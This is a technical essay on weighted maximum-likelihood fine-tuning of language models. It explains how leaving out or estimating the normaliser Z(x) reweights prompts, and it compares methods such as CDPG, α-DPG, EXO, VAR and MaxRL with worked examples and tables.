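Rejection sampling discards most of the responses it draws, whereas weighted maximum likelihood keeps them all and multiplies each response's log-probability by a weight that grows with its reward. This is a form of distillation with the tilted policy as the teacher. The weights control how strongly training favours good responses over bad ones and how much each prompt counts relative to the others. If the weights are not divided by the normaliser Z(x), each prompt counts in proportion to Z(x).

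### The normaliser as a prompt weight

The cross-entropy between the tilted policy and the student on one prompt is

C(x) = −Σ_y π*(y|x) log π(y|x).

This is KL(π*‖π), the forward KL divergence, plus the entropy of π*, which training can't change. Its minimum is therefore at π = π*. (The objective J contains the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*).) Since samples from π* are expensive, we can substitute the formula for π* and average over reference responses:

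C(x) = −(1/Z(x)) · average of exp(r(x,y)/β) log π(y|x).

The correct weight for a reference response is therefore exp(r/β)/Z(x). If we leave out the division, the loss becomes

−average of exp(r(x,y)/β) log π(y|x) = Z(x) · C(x).

Peters and Schaal used this kind of loss, called reward-weighted regression, for robot control in 2007. The factor Z(x) only rescales the loss when there is a single prompt, but with many prompts it gives the easy prompt 90 times the weight of the hard one and 6,200 times the weight of the rare one.

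As with filtered datasets, these weights don't matter to a model that can fit every prompt separately, but a real network has to compromise. Suppose the easy and hard prompts are yes-or-no questions that the student can't tell apart. The correct answer to the easy one is "yes", which the reference policy gives 90% of the time. The correct answer to the hard one is "no", which it gives only 1% of the time. If both prompts have equal weight, the best compromise is to answer "no" half the time. If the weights are Z(x), the best compromise is to answer "no" 1.1% of the time, so training barely raises the success rate on the hard prompt.

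Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards changes these weights, though it leaves the tilted policy the same. Adding 0.5 to every reward on the hard prompt multiplies its weight by 148, to about 32,800, which is more than the easy prompt's weight. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward before computing the weights removes any such constant, but the hard prompt then outweighs the easy one by about 80 to 1.

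The weights exaggerate the imbalance at the start of training, because the policy has little left to learn on the easy prompt. If the log-odds of success on each prompt could move independently, C(x) would push them by the tilted policy's success rate minus the current policy's.

| Prompt | Z(x) | Initial push, not divided by Z(x) | Initial push, divided by Z(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19,824 | 1,982 | 0.10 |
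| Hard | 221 | 218 | 0.99 |
| Rare | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.69 |

The division changes the easy prompt's influence on training from about 9 times the hard prompt's to about a tenth of it.

### Average success or log success?

Leaving out Z(x) isn't always a mistake. Suppose the responses come from the current policy, which also serves as the reference, and rewards are 0 or 1. The average score is zero, so we can subtract 1 from every weight exp(r/β) without changing the average update. Incorrect responses then have a weight of zero, and the gradient of −C(x) is

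[(exp(1/β) − 1)/Z(x)] · ∇p,

where p is the current success rate. Multiplying by Z(x) leaves the same factor on every prompt, which gives the gradient of the average success rate, the usual goal of reinforcement learning. Dividing by Z(x) gives the gradient of log Z(x), which is close to the gradient of log p when p is well above exp(−1/β). The choice is therefore between raising average success and raising average log success, as with the filtered datasets in rejection sampling. This equivalence requires fresh samples. With a fixed set of reference responses, the undivided loss keeps weighting each cross-entropy by the original Z(x).

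*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) describes several reinforcement learning methods by the factor that multiplies ∇p. Its own method weights each response by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the weights in each group sum to one. In large groups, this gives the factor above, so β sets the balance between the two goals. The table applies these factors to the running example.

| Method | Factor on ∇p | Easy | Hard | Rare |
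|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |
| Division by Z(x), β = 0.1 | (exp(1/β) − 1)/Z(x) | 1.1 | 99.6 | 6,878 |
| Log success | 1/p | 1.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| MaxRL, 8 responses | (1 − (1 − p)⁸)/p | 1.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which averages the gradients of the correct responses in a group and makes no update if there are none. *RL2ML* (2026) explains that this estimator is unbiased for a truncated version of log p, where p is the probability of success. With N responses, the prompt's weighting factor can't exceed N, because successes that aren't sampled get no weight. Equivalently, *ANCORA* (2026) states that the average update over all groups is the gradient of log p multiplied by the chance of at least one success.

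There is some evidence that favouring hard prompts helps. In tests on mazes and grade-school maths, MaxRL found at least one correct response on a larger share of prompts than GRPO did, and the gap persisted as training continued. The additional prompts gave MaxRL a training signal that GRPO lacked.

The prompt weights also matter for a recent argument about self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that sees extra information, such as a reference solution. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that if this teacher were the tilted policy, the policy gradient and the gradients of both KL divergences would point in the same direction on any single prompt. Their sizes would differ, because the forward KL gradient has the factor above, while the reverse KL gradient has a factor of 1/β on every prompt. Averaged over many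 prompts, the forward KL gradient can therefore point in a different direction from the other two, even if the teacher is exactly the tilted policy.

Adhinarta and colleagues found that the gradients of two self-distillation methods, SDPO and OPSD, aligned poorly with the policy gradient on held-out problems. A poor teacher is a more likely cause than prompt weights. The weights probably explain little of the poor alignment, since GRPO also reweights prompts and its gradients aligned better, and SDPO uses a reverse KL. On unseen coding problems, SDPO lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7.

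### Estimating Z(x) for each prompt

Korbak and colleagues tested the effect of dividing by Z(x) in their work on all-or-nothing conditions. Their method is called conditional distributional policy gradients (CDPG). Under such conditions, Z(x) is the original model's success rate. CDPG samples from the policy in training and corrects for this with an importance weight. An acceptable response has a weight of

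π_ref(y|x) / (Z(x) · π(y|x)),

and any other response has a weight of zero. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw 32 prompts and sample 32 responses to each from the current policy (64 for code).
2. For each prompt, average π_ref/π over the responses, counting unacceptable ones as zero. This average is Ẑ(x).
3. Update the model with the gradient of each response's log-probability, multiplied by its weight.

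The comparison method, labelled DPG after the earlier algorithm for models without prompts, replaces Ẑ(x) with a running average over all prompts. This weights each prompt's cross-entropy in proportion to Z(x), as in the undivided loss.

One task was to translate English sentences into French with numbers written as digits. The original model met this condition 0.6% of the time. CDPG raised the rate to about 70% and did far better than DPG. In the paper's five randomly chosen translations, CDPG met the condition four times and DPG once. Another task was to write summaries in which every named person or place appeared in the source text. DPG did worse than CDPG on every measure there, and its divergence from the target began to rise again about halfway through training, while CDPG's kept falling.

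For code, CDPG raised the share of Python functions that compile from about 40% to 65%. DPG came much closer to CDPG on this task, as expected given that Z(x) varies less between code prompts.

CDPG doesn't fully equalise the prompts' weights, because a group with no acceptable response produces no update. At the start of training, CDPG therefore behaves like MaxRL. With 32 responses per prompt, the three prompts in the running example would have average weights of 1, 0.27 and 0.003. These are still much more even than the relative weights of 1, 0.011 and 0.0001 that come from weighting by success rate. On the translation task, if every sentence had the average success rate, 82% of the first groups would have contained no acceptable translation.

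### α-DPG

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extended this approach to mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The target is the original model's distribution restricted to correct proofs. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL as α approaches 1. A response's reward in training is

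(π*(y|x)/π(y|x))^(1−α) − 1,

limited to at most 10, minus the average for the other responses in its group.

The setting α also controls how much the normaliser matters, since Z(x) enters this formula only as Z(x)^−(1−α). At the start of training, with an exact Z(x) and no limit, the first term for a correct response at α = 0 is 1.1 on the easy prompt and 100 on the hard one. These values become 1.05 and 10 at α = 0.5, and both are almost exactly 1 at α = 0.999. A larger α also reduces the effect of errors in Z(x). A tenfold error changes the term tenfold at α = 0 but by only 0.2% at α = 0.999.

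The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model and 200 test problems. The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Method | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
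| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Low values of α solved more problems but needed more attempts. The differences in the last column are small, since two percentage points are only four problems. The prompt weights could still explain the pattern, because a low α puts more weight on problems that the model rarely solves. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute it instead to the forward KL, which penalises a model for dropping any kind of correct proof. Lowering α causes both effects, so these runs don't separate them.

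They also compared two estimates of Z(x), one from the four responses already sampled for each problem and one from 128 responses sampled from the original model before training. The larger sample gave no clear advantage, so they chose the four-response estimate, which required no extra sampling.

This doesn't show that four samples estimate Z(x) accurately. When the same four responses supply both Ẑ(x) and the training data, π*/π can't exceed 4 for any of them. With 128 samples, the ratio could be much larger, but the limit of 10 would cap it. The test also included few very hard prompts, because the training problems had been selected as solvable. The importance-weighted estimate also gets more accurate during training. When the policy reaches the target, π_ref/π equals Z(x) for every response, so even one sample gives the exact value.

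The formulas as printed imply that the limit of 10 never applies to the four-sample version. But Kruszewski and colleagues report that training is unstable without the limit when α is 0.5 or less, so the code may compute Z(x) or the ratio differently.

Their paper also argues that fine-tuning on the original model's correct responses minimises the same forward KL. The last step of the derivation drops 1/Z(x) and replaces the equals sign with "proportional to". That is valid for one prompt, but over a dataset it weights each prompt by Z(x) instead of equally.

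### Dividing by the group's own weights

A simple way to estimate Z(x) is to use the average weight in a group of N reference responses. The weight for response i becomes

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β).

Normalising the weights within each prompt makes them sum to 1 and cancels any offset that depends only on the prompt. Easy, hard and rare prompts therefore get the same total weight, whatever their normalisers.

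When every response in a group fails, all the rewards are equal, so each response has a weight of 1/N and the loss becomes ordinary imitation of N wrong answers. With rewards of 0 and 1 at β = 0.1, the student's target is almost the same as when it imitates the best of N responses. For groups of eight, the success rate on the hard prompt is then only 7.7%, and more data doesn't raise it if the groups stay the same size.

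Dropping groups in which every response failed stops the student from imitating those responses, but it brings back the uneven prompt weights of MaxRL, because the student then trains only on groups with at least one success. It also requires a clear definition of failure. With a learned reward, even if all eight answers in a group are bad, the best one still gets the largest weight.

For responses from the current policy, a neater solution is to subtract 1/N from every weight. In a group where every response fails, the weights become zero, so the group has no effect. The subtraction doesn't change the average update, because the average score is zero. With stored responses, however, it changes the target, and the loss can fall without limit as the probabilities of low-weight responses go to zero.

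### Matching within a set of responses

EXO (efficient exact optimisation) solves the problem for stored responses by also normalising the student's side of the equation. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) sample K responses from the reference policy and define two distributions over them. The first gives response i a probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/β), and the second uses exp(ℓᵢ) instead, where ℓᵢ is the student's log-ratio. EXO minimises the reverse KL from the second to the first.

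The two distributions agree exactly when r/β − ℓ is the same for every response in the set. This is also the condition for the variance loss to be zero, so EXO belongs with the methods that cancel Z(x). If all K responses fail, both distributions are uniform at the start of training, so the loss makes no update. Weighted maximum likelihood would train the model to imitate the failures here.

Ji and colleagues prove that as K goes to infinity, the gradient of EXO's loss matches that of the usual KL-penalised objective, even if the student can't represent the tilted policy exactly. With a finite K, the first update is already familiar. It pushes each response's log-ratio by

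(rᵢ − r̄)/(βK),

where r̄ is the mean reward of the set. This is an ordinary policy gradient with the mean reward as its baseline, so on average EXO begins with the same factor on ∇p for every prompt.

The EXO paper compares EXO with a version that minimises the forward KL within the set, which it describes as a general form of DPO. The forward-KL version's first update pushes each log-ratio by wᵢ − 1/K, which gives more weight to prompts with fewer successes. In a set of eight responses at β = 0.1, the combined push on correct responses is 0.87 if one is correct and 0.5 if four are. For EXO, the figures are 1.1 and 2.5.

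In 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred EXO's summary to the one that human annotators had chosen, compared with 52% for PPO and 41% for the forward version. On a task of writing positive film reviews, the forward version got worse when K rose from four to eight, while EXO did not. Ji and colleagues suggest that the forward KL spreads probability over responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The comparison doesn't isolate this explanation, because the two losses also weight prompts differently and had the same temperature settings in the main experiments.

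### What VAR's batch estimate averages

A dataset with one response per prompt has no groups to normalise. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, address this with a method called VAR. Its loss uses the exact weight, exp(r/β)/Z(x), and estimates Z(x) from the other examples in a small batch. For prompt xᵢ in a batch of B examples, the estimate is

Ẑ(xᵢ) = (1/B) Σⱼ exp(r(xᵢ,yⱼ)/β) · π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ).

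The sum for prompt xᵢ runs over every response in the batch, including those written for other prompts. The reward model scores each response again as an answer to xᵢ, so the sum doesn't use rewards computed for other prompts. For example, if the batch contains a chemistry question and a request for a limerick, the reward model scores the limerick as an answer to the chemistry question.

A larger problem is that the formula, like RPO's estimate, counts the reference probabilities twice. It would still be correct apart from a constant if the responses in a batch were spread uniformly over all possible responses. Du and colleagues assume this, but eight real answers to eight questions are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible text.

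Suppose the chemistry answer has a log-probability of −60 given its own prompt, and the limerick has one of −200 given the chemistry prompt. At β = 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1 can change the balance by at most 10 nats, so the limerick contributes essentially nothing. Only the response's own term remains, and the weight becomes

exp(r(xᵢ,yᵢ)/β)/Ẑ(xᵢ) ≈ B/π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ).

The reward cancels, so a bad answer has the same weight as an equally likely good one. The weight for this response is around 10^27, and less likely responses have even larger weights. Training could not work with weights this large, so the code probably rescales the probabilities, perhaps by averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

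Rescaling would restore only a little of the reward's influence. Suppose a prompt's own response has a rescaled probability of 0.5, and seven unrelated responses, all with a reward of 0, have 0.05 each. A correct answer then has a weight of 16 and an incorrect one has 9.4, a ratio of 1.7 compared with the exact ratio of 22,026.

Du and colleagues varied the batch size with a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. They also tested eight dedicated reference responses per prompt.

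| Source of the estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Batch of 2 | 67.49 |
| Batch of 4 | 68.28 |
| Batch of 8 | 68.42 |
| 8 dedicated responses | 68.32 |

They conclude that the batch estimate is better and takes less compute. They found that its variance fell sharply as the batch size rose from two to eight, and that estimates from dedicated samples were noisier when there were few samples. But low variance doesn't show that an estimate is close to Z(x), since a formula that always returned the same number would have no variance.

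A simpler explanation for the flat scores is that the weights hardly mattered. In this experiment, VAR trained on the highest-scoring of four responses to each prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning on such responses may already work well. DPO scored 57.44 on the same benchmarks, but the results table includes no model trained on VAR's responses with equal weights, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from weighting by reward.

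### Noisy weights and clipping

Even with an exact Z(x), a few responses can dominate the loss. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same amount of noise. For N reference responses, it is N/(1 + v), where v is the relative variance of exp(r/β). At β = 0.1, 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 900 on the easy prompt, 10 on the hard one and less than 1 on the rare one. On the rare prompt, 90% of samples of this size contain no correct response.

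CDPG and α-DPG sample from the policy being trained, which reduces this noise over time. Kruszewski and colleagues note that the updated policy produces acceptable responses more often than the original model. Its importance weights also become more even, and all equal 1 when the policy matches the target. At the start, the policy is the same as the reference, so the weights are very uneven.

Many developers clip large weights, which reduces noise but adds bias. The table shows what happens in the running example if we divide by the exact Z(x) and then clip every weight at 10.

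| Prompt | Largest weight before clipping | Target success rate before clipping | Target success rate after clipping | Total weight of the prompt after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.1 | 99.9995% | 99.9995% | 1.00 |
| Hard | 99.6 | 99.6% | 95.7% | 0.10 |
| Rare | 6,878 | 69% | 0.3% | 0.31 |

On the hard prompt, clipping barely changes the target but reduces the prompt's influence to a tenth. On the rare prompt, it changes the target almost completely. Each incorrect response has a weight of 0.31, which is too small to clip, and there are about 10,000 of them for every correct one, so nearly all of the student's training goes towards imitating incorrect responses. With targets that exclude incorrect responses, like those of CDPG and α-DPG, clipping at the start of training reduces a hard prompt's influence without making the student imitate incorrect responses.

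Du and colleagues raise a different objection to clipping, which PPO and similar methods use to limit the ratio of new to old probabilities. They argue that it hides small differences in reward. If two responses have rewards of 100 and 99, a clipped method may treat them almost equally. The tilted policy multiplies the first response's probability by a factor 2.7 times as large as the second's at β = 1, and 22,026 times as large at β = 0.1. The objection is fair for the target, but weights that preserve such a ratio also make training noisy.

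Sampling directly from the target would avoid the weights. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for the special case where the reward is the model's own log-probability. The tilted policy is then the original distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. The method samples from this distribution in advance and trains on the samples by ordinary maximum likelihood. Prompts with the same number of samples get the same weight, whatever their normalisers. Differences in Z(x) then affect how much compute sampling takes rather than the loss.
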